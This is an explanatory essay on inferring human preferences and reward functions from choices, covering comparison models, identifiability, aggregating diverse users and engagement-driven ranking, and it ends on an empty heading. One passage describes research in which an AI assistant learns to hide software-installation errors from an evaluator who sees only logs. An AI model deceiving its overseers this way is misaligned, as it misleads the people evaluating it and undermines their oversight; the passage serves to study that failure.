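Researchers who train systems on comparisons often show people short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip and applies Bradley–Terry to the totals. Knox and colleagues prove that under this model, even unlimited comparisons can fail to determine the best policy in three cases.

The gamble is one of these cases, and people answer it without noise. The same problem can arise when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose the direct way out of a maze takes one step with a penalty of 10, while a detour takes two steps. People who compare single steps will prefer a step of the detour to the direct exit whether the penalty for each detour step is 4 or 6, but the detour is the better route only if it is 4.

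Noise doesn't help when tasks can vary in length. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every reward turns the loss into a gain of 1, and the best policy is then to wander forever. If people compare clips of four steps each, both totals rise by 8 and their difference stays the same, so both reward functions predict the same answers. Knox and colleagues had this problem in their experiments, where the usual model did very badly until they added a fix. This is consistent with the last row of the table, because Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between clips of different lengths, and even between a single step and no steps. Including some pairs of unequal length is a fairly easy way for a study to address the problem.

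The last case arises when each clip is a single step and the analyst doesn't know the discount factor. Under $R$, people will rank the film after a preview (10) above the film on its own (8), and both above the preview (0), however much they discount the future. But the best route includes the preview at a discount factor of 0.9 and not at 0.5. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known projects that trained language models on human comparisons used one-step clips.

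"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proposes that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. If a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step, two clips of two steps each have the same total reward, −2. But if both start in the same place, the one that ends nearer the goal has less regret. If people do judge clips this way, unlimited comparisons always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, whether or not their answers are noisy. In a delivery game played on a grid, the regret model also predicted the preferences of paid online workers better than the usual model, which assumes that people compare total reward. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in tasks where they have little expertise.

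People may also not see everything they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The person evaluating it sees only a log, and judges by the average value of what might have happened, weighted by how likely they think each possibility is. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely and acts as if such a log is worth 5. Both cases could be worth 5, or either could be worth 10 and the other 0. A system could therefore learn a high value for hiding errors, and would then hide them.

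This ambiguity remains even if the analyst knows exactly what the evaluator believes. Write $G$ for the list of returns of all possible sequences and $B$ for the table of beliefs that converts these returns into an expected return for each log. Any change to $G$ that $B$ converts to zero has no effect on the data. Some of these changes are impossible, because no set of rewards for individual states would produce them. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, all of these changes are impossible, so the evaluator's answers determine the returns up to a constant.

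Lang and colleagues simulated four settings, and a system that assumed the evaluator saw everything learned the wrong policy in all of them. A system that took the evaluator's beliefs into account learned the best policy in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that, where the ambiguity vanishes, small errors in the analyst's model of these beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated returns. Even an approximate model may be hard to get, since different evaluators will believe different things about the same log.

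### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows how preferences lead to behaviour: people choose the better option, or at least choose it more often. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the analyst has to learn this too. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$.

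Suppose a viewer always picks a tutorial over a prank video. They may like tutorials more and choose well, or they may like pranks more and always choose what they like least. To make this general, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

and the two people behave identically in every possible situation. If $p$ is perfectly rational, $-p$ is perfectly irrational. Observing more menus doesn't help, and neither does the frequency of mistakes, because both are the same for the two people. Potential shaping leaves the best decision alone, but here the best decision for one person is the worst for the other.

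Every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function. Scientists usually prefer simple explanations in such cases, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. The pair determines the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But some absurd pairs are almost that simple, because they add only a line or two to a description of the behaviour. One describes a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another describes a person whose only wish, at every moment, is to do exactly what they are doing. The pair $(-p, -R)$ is also about as simple as $(p, R)$, since it adds only two minus signs.

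A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it would have to include details of how people behave irrationally. For example, psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim about length is a conjecture, and their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen pair short. But the problem of opposite preferences doesn't depend on the conjecture. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve it, and neither does penalising only the complexity of the planner or only that of the reward function.

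Their poker example makes it more plausible that the same choice could come from opposite preferences. Alice has a strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that he is probably bluffing. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and believe from his confidence that he will. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites, yet calling is rational in both, given what she believes about Bob's hand. To tell the cases apart, an observer would need to know how she reached her decision or see what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

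The theorem shows that choices alone can't rule out that viewers systematically choose what they hate, though it gives no reason to think they do, and hardly anyone believes it. Every method of estimating utility from choices assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. This assumption is hard to doubt for somebody picking between two videos, but less obvious for a viewer who is still watching at three in the morning. Models of impulsive users need a further assumption about which choices count as mistakes.

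One reply is to build known biases into the planner. For example, researchers have inferred people's preferences together with how short-sighted they are. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred rewards, and a more accurate model reduced them. This helps, but somebody first had to decide that short-sightedness is a bias rather than a preference for living in the present.

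Researchers can measure people's mistakes directly in tasks whose goal is known. If a researcher pays people to find the shortest route, every detour is an error. An analyst can use these errors to learn a planner, which is a model of how people plan, and then apply it to tasks whose goal is unknown. This assumes that the participants wanted the money and that they make the same kinds of mistakes in other tasks. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team ran into significant practical difficulties.

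Asking the viewer whether they like tutorials would not determine their preference either, because answering a question is also behaviour, and a perfectly contrary person would give the wrong answer. An analyst who relies on stated preferences has to assume that people mostly answer sincerely and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In one experiment, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

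Armstrong and Mindermann propose looking for normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational that nobody could deduce from observation. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak ones would be enough for an analyst to learn the rest from data. Modelling biases, using tasks with known goals and asking people arguably all do this, since each relies on an assumption that behaviour can't confirm. A builder can at least choose the most believable assumption and write it down.

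### Choosing when several candidates remain

A builder often has to act while several utility functions still fit the data. Minimax regret is a rule for doing this without deciding how likely each one is. The regret of a policy under a given utility function is how far it falls short of the best policy under that function, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose three policies have these scores under two candidate utility functions on a common scale:

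| Policy | Score under $U_1$ | Score under $U_2$ | Regret under $U_1$ | Regret under $U_2$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The rule picks B, which can't fall more than 3 points short. B isn't the best policy under either function, so a builder who picked one function and maximised it would never choose B.

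The rule needs both functions to be on a common scale. If $U_2$ were measured in units a tenth of the size, its scores would be 0, 60 and 90, the largest regrets would be 90, 30 and 10, and the rule would pick C. Choice data often leave the scale undetermined, so the builder has to fix it another way, for instance by expressing both functions in money. The zero point doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every score under $U_2$ leaves the regrets unchanged.

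Adding a policy can also change the rule's choice among the existing ones, even when the rule rejects the new policy. Economists have long disliked this defect. Adding a policy D that scores −1 under $U_1$ and 17 under $U_2$ changes the largest regrets to 17 for A, 11 for B, 10 for C and 11 for D, so the rule now chooses C instead of B. A builder who can put even rough probabilities on $U_1$ and $U_2$ can avoid this by maximising the expected score. Among the original three policies, B has the highest expected score whenever the probability of $U_1$ is between 30% and 67%, so the two approaches often agree.

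Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the same idea to reward functions. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the data and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit. When the task is to find a good policy, the loss is regret. That worst-case loss, which is 3 in the example above, also measures how uninformative the data are for the decision. Skalse and Abate instead measure ambiguity by the greatest distance between two reward functions that the data can't separate, which is useful when the builder doesn't yet know what the reward function will be used for.

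Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, addresses the narrower problem of estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that fit the data and reports the midpoint. They tested it on six pieces of feedback from a simulated driver called Alice, who values three kinds of object on a road. The feedback fitted differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm's estimate was 0.20, with a possible error of up to 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. An arbitrary reward function that fitted the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64, twice as much. The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback weren't enough to establish which policy Alice prefers.

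Caution doesn't help much when the candidate reward functions are exact opposites. Suppose that recommending tutorials scores 10 under $R$ and −10 under $-R$, recommending pranks scores the reverse, and recommending nothing scores 0 under both. The largest possible regret is 20 for tutorials, 20 for pranks and 10 for nothing, so under minimax regret the system recommends nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result that if every reward function is possible, any policy might have at least half the worst possible regret. The rule is useful only if the builder assumes something about how people choose.

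### Finding out whether an ambiguity matters

A builder can check whether an ambiguity affects a particular decision as follows:

1. List the options that are really available, and the utility or reward functions that fit the data. Write down the assumptions that excluded the rest.
2. Find the best option under each candidate. If one option is best under all of them, choose it and stop.
3. Otherwise, put the candidates on a common scale and calculate each option's largest regret. If the smallest of these is tolerable, choose that option.
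4. If it isn't, look for an observation that the candidates predict differently, such as a choice from a new menu, and collect it.
5. If the candidates predict the same behaviour everywhere, more observations of behaviour won't help. Somebody has to choose between them on other grounds and defend the choice.
6. Repeat the check when the environment changes.

Suppose the service whose viewers used to like exactly the videos they finished has moved its like button, and now has to choose between a video that viewers finished without liking and another it knows is worth 2. Its old records show only that finishing a video adds between 0 and 5 to its value. The service could lose up to 2 points by recommending the finished video and up to 3 by recommending the other, so under minimax regret it would recommend the finished one. If a possible loss of 2 is too much, the service can ask some of the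 viewers who finished a video without liking it to rate it. If their ratings show that finishing adds at least 2, the finished video is at least as good as the other under all the weights that are still possible, and the service can recommend it without learning the exact weights.

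## Combining people who want different things

A service usually fits one utility function to the choices of all its users, even when they disagree. Suppose that 60% of users prefer video A to video B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B by 5 units. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. But average utility favours B by $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$. If every gap had been 1 unit, A would still have won 60% of comparisons, but average utility would have favoured A by 0.2. The service can't tell these two populations apart by collecting more comparisons of this kind.

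Mistakes reveal a little about how strong preferences are, because people make fewer of them when they care more. With standard Bradley–Terry noise, A would win 44% of comparisons in the first population and 55% in the second. But people with strong preferences hardly ever make mistakes, so the frequencies stop reflecting how strong those preferences are. If 60% preferred A by 5 and 40% preferred B by 10, A would still win 60% of the time, although B's average utility would be higher by 1.

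### What a single fit ranks

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if people compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning against the other options. Borda's election rule produces the same order by giving a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them. The result holds because the fitted utilities make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. When all options face the same opponents, an option with more wins needs a higher utility.

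Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how this can favour an option that nobody likes much. Three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Utility to group 1 | Utility to group 2 | Utility to group 3 | Average utility | Borda count without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |
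| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but wins two-thirds of its comparisons. With Bradley–Terry noise, it still comes first, but only narrowly (50.3% against 49.8%).

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, as they might if they came only from passing moods. The two rankings are more likely to differ when some options divide people more than others, as the long and short summaries do.

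An option's Borda count also depends on which other options people compare it with. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different groups of people valued each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

Users can exploit the rule too. Someone who likes A best and sees B as its main rival can help A by reporting that B is worse than everything else.

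Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. In one version, option $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a variance $\sigma_a^2$, and it beats $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Training adjusts the means and variances to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A large variance suggests that an option's value depends on something missing from the data, such as who is judging it.

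They tested this on HH-RLHF without telling the model which judgements were about helpfulness and which were about harmlessness. Differences between the options' means accounted for 89% of the variation in utility when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for both together, so the method did detect the conflict. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on both kinds of data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer at the 1st percentile of its distribution preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two points lower. Scoring answers by their averages instead gave 32%, so the improvement came from using the low percentile.

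The method doesn't always recover average utility. Its formula treats the utilities of $a$ and $b$ as independent, so it can't represent a population in which the people who love one video hate the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons.

### How much average utility a single fit can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by dividing the best possible average utility by the average utility that a method achieves. They call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies them by a number $k$, so people make fewer mistakes when $k$ is larger. If each person answers only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

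$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $k$ is 5.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose that 2.5% of users value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The special option has an average utility of 0.025, about two and a half times that of any other. But when $k$ is 5, almost exactly half of users choose it in any comparison, because a gap of 1 shifts a person's choices only about forty times as much as a gap of 0.01, despite being a hundred times as large. Comparisons between the other options also split evenly, so the data don't distinguish the special option.

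Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model can do worse. Its distortion is at least about $k$ when $k$ is large, and at most the square of the expression above, which is 6.4 when $k$ is 5. These bounds apply when the builder can pick any option. Developers of language models usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with $k$.

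A voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves the lowest possible distortion, as does its counterpart for language models, Nash learning from human feedback. The rule chooses a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against any alternative. It is still a form of majority rule, so if people's choices had no noise, it would pick A in the first example, even though B has higher average utility.

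Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Shirali and colleagues simulated users who liked short, medium-length or long conversations, and trained an ordinary reward model on their pooled choices. The model agreed with the true average utility on 89.6% of test pairs.

### When hidden groups can be recovered

A builder could avoid the problem by finding the groups and estimating a utility function for each. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show why one anonymous comparison per person isn't enough to do this. Suppose half of users weigh a video's features one way and the other half weigh them in exactly the opposite way. If someone in the first half picks video A over video B with probability $p$, someone in the second picks A with probability $1-p$. Every comparison then splits evenly,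 just as it would if nobody had any preference.

Letting people choose from three options can distinguish users who disagree from users who are indifferent. Suppose three videos differ only in seriousness, with scores of 1, 0 and −1, and half of users give seriousness a weight of 2 while the other half give it a weight of −2. Then 44% of users pick the most serious video, 44% the least serious and 12% the one in between. Indifferent users would pick each a third of the time.

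Fox and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2012. If each person chooses once from three or more options, their choices determine the whole distribution of weights, provided that utility is a weighted sum of known features, the features vary enough, and extreme weights are sufficiently rare. The options shown must also be unrelated to people's tastes, which isn't true when a recommender picks them to suit each user. Many varied comparisons by the same person can also identify that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very large for language models.

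Chidambaram and colleagues look for the groups by starting with several copies of a model and repeating two steps. First, they estimate how likely each person is to belong to each group, based on how well each copy predicts that person's choices. Then they retrain each copy, giving more weight to the people likely to be in its group.

In a simulation with one choice per person and two exactly opposite personalities, the method predicted both groups' preferences with 58% accuracy after three-way choices, and with 52% and 55% after pairwise ones. The improvement may be partly because a choice among three options carries more information than a choice between two. Models trained with the true groups and more data reached 76% and 77%. In another simulation, based on opinion polls from four countries and with 32 answers per person, separate models were slightly more accurate than a single model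 for Britain and Pakistan, and slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

### Asking the same person again

Asking users the same question again shows whether they disagree with each other or just answer inconsistently. In the first example, two randomly chosen users disagree 48% of the time, but no user changes their answer. If every user instead picked A at random 60% of the time, both rates would be 48%. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement exactly. The gap doesn't show whether inconsistent answers come from noise or from people with no preference who had to pick something, but a "no preference" button would separate these cases.

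To find out which option has the higher average utility, a builder also needs to know how strong each person's preference is. If someone picks A over B with probability $p$, the Bradley–Terry model makes their utility gap

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^m - (1-p)^m}{m} .$$

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) uses this sum to calculate how many repetitions are needed. Since $p^m$ is the chance that A wins $m$ times in a row, $d$ repetitions are enough to estimate the first $d$ terms without bias, and the rest of the sum shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. If $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility that the builder wants to detect, the number of repetitions needed per person for each task therefore grows like $\log(1/\Delta)$. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate, because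 two populations can give the same pattern of answers over $d$ repetitions and still have opposite rankings by average utility.

The obvious method is to estimate each person's gap by maximum likelihood, cap the estimate at the largest possible value and average the results. This needs far more repetitions, because the cap makes the strongest preferences look weaker than they are, and the number of repetitions has to grow at least like $1/\Delta^2$ to keep this bias small. One of Aiyer and Shao's alternatives gives a person who picks A in $w$ of $d$ comparisons a score of $H_w - H_{d-w}$, where $H_w = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1w$ and $H_0 = 0$. A person who picks A in three of four comparisons scores 0.83, and one who picks it in all four scores 2.08. Maximum likelihood without a cap would give 1.10 and infinity.

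Another of their methods chooses the number of repetitions at random for each person and gives the later answers extra weight. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task on average, although a few people had to answer many more. The number of people needed still grows like $1/\Delta^2$. Aiyer and Shao also assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy and that people answer each repetition afresh, which is doubtful if they remember their earlier answers. Existing data rarely include enough repetitions. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

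Shirali and colleagues instead collect one answer from each type of user. Suppose a panel has three people who prefer A by 1 and two who prefer B by 5. Multiplying their odds of picking A over B gives $e^{3-10} = e^{-7}$, so the panel unanimously picks B about 1,100 times as often as it unanimously picks A. The exponent is the sum of the utility gaps, which is what the builder wants to know. But only about 2% of such panels are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any method that trains a model directly on the panels' choices can learn the average correctly only if it ignores every panel that isn't unanimous.

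Builders who can't collect either kind of data can make a further assumption. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) fits utilities by how often the higher-scored option wins, ignoring the size of the gap. The method assumes a kind of symmetry in how users differ, so that the option most users prefer in each pair also has the higher average utility. In simulations, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. In the first example, where a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority, it would choose A.

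### Other signals of strength

People often choose faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this without assuming an exact relation between time and utility. It ranks each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest, so that a slow reader's times are compared only with each other, and trains a model to predict larger utility gaps for the faster ones. With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match Bradley–Terry.

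Real response times didn't help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' judgements of language model answers. They suggest the times were uninformative because workers also had to rate and justify their choices. Asking workers whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

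Ranking comparisons by how many workers agreed did better, with a gain of 3.0 points. But agreement is a poor measure of how strongly each person feels. In the first example, the 60–40 split would make the choice between A and B look unimportant, even though 40% of users care a great deal about it.

### Choosing whose preferences count

Knowing everyone's utilities would still leave the builder to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose that a majority of 60% and a minority of 40% have these utilities for three options:

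| Option | Majority | Minority | Average | Utility to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 8.2 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8 |

A majority vote picks A, average utility picks B, and maximising the utility of the worse-off group picks C.

The last two rules require comparing one person's utility with another's. Choices don't provide this comparison, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Dividing all the minority's utilities by five doesn't change their preferences, but it gives A the highest average (6.16, against 5.96 for B and 5.44 for C). Adding 10 to them instead keeps the averages in the same order but makes the majority the worse-off group, so the rule that protects the worse-off group picks A. Majority voting avoids the problem because it ignores how strongly people prefer each option.

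Aiyer and Shao's assumption of equal noise gives a common unit, but it also makes a careless person's preferences count for less than a careful person's. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives people a more equal say. But in the example with two videos, it turns every gap into 1 unit, so A wins no matter how strongly the minority feels. Asking how much people would pay, as Whitfill and Slocum did, gives more weight to those with more money. More choice data won't settle which of these distortions is most acceptable, so a builder has to decide.

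Even when people's utilities share a common unit, the zero point of each person's scale is arbitrary. Because of this, Shirali and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that only weighted averages of people's utilities rank options the same way for every set of utilities consistent with the comparisons. So a builder can't protect the worst-off group using comparisons alone, but can with extra information about how well off people are. Shirali and colleagues also say that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

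Chidambaram and colleagues apply minimax regret to groups of users, choosing the option whose largest regret for any group is smallest. This requires measuring every group's preferences in the same unit, but not from the same zero point. In the table, the largest regrets are 6 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so the rule picks B. In their simulation based on opinion polls, a model trained this way had a largest regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a model trained on everyone's pooled choices.

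Giving each group its own objective avoids most of the conflict. If the majority gets A and the minority gets C, both groups get their favourite and average utility rises to 9.2. But the service has to identify each user's group, and it can't personalise something that everyone shares, such as a public leaderboard. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes.

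## When people do not endorse their own choices

Even a service that gives each group of users its own objective has to deal with people who regret their own choices. Someone who watches videos until three in the morning may later wish they had gone to bed, but a builder who estimates utilities from clicks will count every video as one they wanted. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a builder to a party host whose guest absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may hope nobody refills it, although refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine. Their model assumes that the platform's owners only want to make users happy, so any failure comes from how they interpret behaviour, not from greed.

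### Two selves in one session

In the model, a user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time, and two selves share control. The reflective self thinks ahead, while the impulsive self only reacts to the current item. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe a session:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
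- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session then goes as follows:

1. The reflective self opens the app only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile, knowing that the impulsive self may prolong it.
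2. While the reflective self is interested, each item brings a net gain of $v - W$ on average. This lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average.
3. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing and still cost $W$ each. The user leaves as soon as an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self, which adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average.

Adding the two stretches together gives

$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

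If net utility would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose that $W = 1$, $v = 2$ and $q = 0.75$, and that the platform tries out content that is more and more moreish:

| $p$ | Average session length | Average net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 items | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 items | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 items | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 items | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | The user quits | 0 |

The reflective self wants to stop after four items on average, whatever the value of $p$, and each item after that lowers the user's utility by 1. The platform sees only session lengths, which increase with every change until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only $p$, the content that maximises session length always gives the user zero net utility. On a real platform, users would differ in how much they tolerate, so they would probably leave gradually.

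### When more engagement means more utility

Sessions also get longer when content holds the reflective self's interest for longer. If $p$ is 0 and $q$ rises from 0.75 to 0.875, the average session grows from 4 items to 8, and net utility grows from 4 to 8. An average session of eight items can therefore have a net utility of 8 or 0, so we can't infer net utility from session length alone.

Videos that are harder to stop watching can also be more enjoyable. Suppose that $v$ is therefore $2 + p$ instead of 2. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens sessions from 4 items to 5 and raises net utility from 4 to 5. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but net utility falls. Sessions are longest at a $p$ of about 0.88, where they average 11.5 items and net utility has fallen to zero.

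Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer with items of lower value. The second can happen even if users have no impulsive self. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep a viewer interested for four items worth 1.5 each, when a better series could teach the same thing in two items worth 3 each. The longer series has a net utility of 2, and the shorter one has a net utility of 4.

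Maximising engagement does little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, suppose that $p$ is never above 0.05, that $v$ is always within 0.05 of 2, and that the best content for users produces sessions of four items. The paper's bound then implies that a platform that maximises session length falls short of the best possible net utility, which is about 4, by at most about 0.5.

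A platform can find out which case it is in by asking users to rate their sessions afterwards. In the example with $v = 2$, a session of one item is worth 1 on average. A session of 20 items is worth 16 if $p$ is 0.5. If $p$ is 0.8, it is worth −3.2, because about 12 of the 20 items come after the reflective self has had enough. Beyond a certain length, longer sessions get better ratings if $q$ is greater than $p$ and worse ratings if $p$ is greater than $q$. The platform can also ask people how much they meant to watch. If they meant to watch four items and watched five, the number of extra items is 1, which equals $p/(1-p)$, so $p$ is 0.5. Minimizing unwanted viewing would be a poor objective, however, because a platform could eliminate it by driving everyone away.

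The model also gives some idea of when reminders to take a break are useful. Mixing two kinds of content averages their values of $p$, $q$ and $v$. Suppose a tenth of the items are reminders that have no value, never appeal to the impulsive self and don't satisfy the user's appetite for content. If the other items have a $p$ of 0.8, the reminders shorten sessions from 8 items to 7 and raise net utility from 0 to about 1. If the other items have a $p$ of 0.5, the reminders lower net utility from 3 to 2.7, because they mostly interrupt people who are enjoying themselves.

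These calculations assume that users know how worthwhile a visit will be on average, and that the content doesn't adapt during a session. They also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. As with the theorem on irrational agents, behaviour alone can't confirm this, since a user whose real preferences were the impulsive ones would watch exactly the same videos.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified in 2023

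Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users whether they wanted the tweets that the site's ranking selected for them. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also answered questions about the political tweets.

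The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the latest ones, in standard deviations of the latter.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (both by 0.24), and they lowered readers' opinion of those opponents (by 0.17). Readers felt slightly happier as well as angrier, so the ranking seems to have favoured strong emotion in general, except in politics, where anger stood out.

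Overall, people in the study liked the ranked timeline's tweets very slightly more than the latest ones. The gain of 0.06 is small for a system that had learned from each user's behaviour, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than showing the newest ones.

Milli and colleagues then built each person a timeline of the ten tweets they most wanted from the twenty or so they had judged. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's timeline, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal without this side effect.

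The audit covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The comparison may also understate the ranking's influence, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and authors learn to write posts that it ranks highly. On the other hand, Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no detectable effect on how people felt about their political opponents after up to three months.

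Twitter became X in July 2023, and X has since replaced the ranking that the audit tested. Social Media Today reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, said the ranking had been "purely AI" since November 2025. In notes from May 2026, X describes a model based on Grok, its language model, that predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post in various ways and combines these predictions into a weighted score. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that X is also developing models that better predict how long users view posts and whether they finish reading them. X therefore still ranks posts by predicted engagement, but the effects may not be the same size as in 2023.

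In the two-selves model, giving more weight to viewing time would be risky because people spend longer on moreish content. X also lowers a post's score if it expects the user to mark the post "not interested", which is a more deliberate response than viewing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick reads the published code as showing that this penalty grew from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 55.72 in December, when a like was worth 0.708.

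### One minute and ten coins

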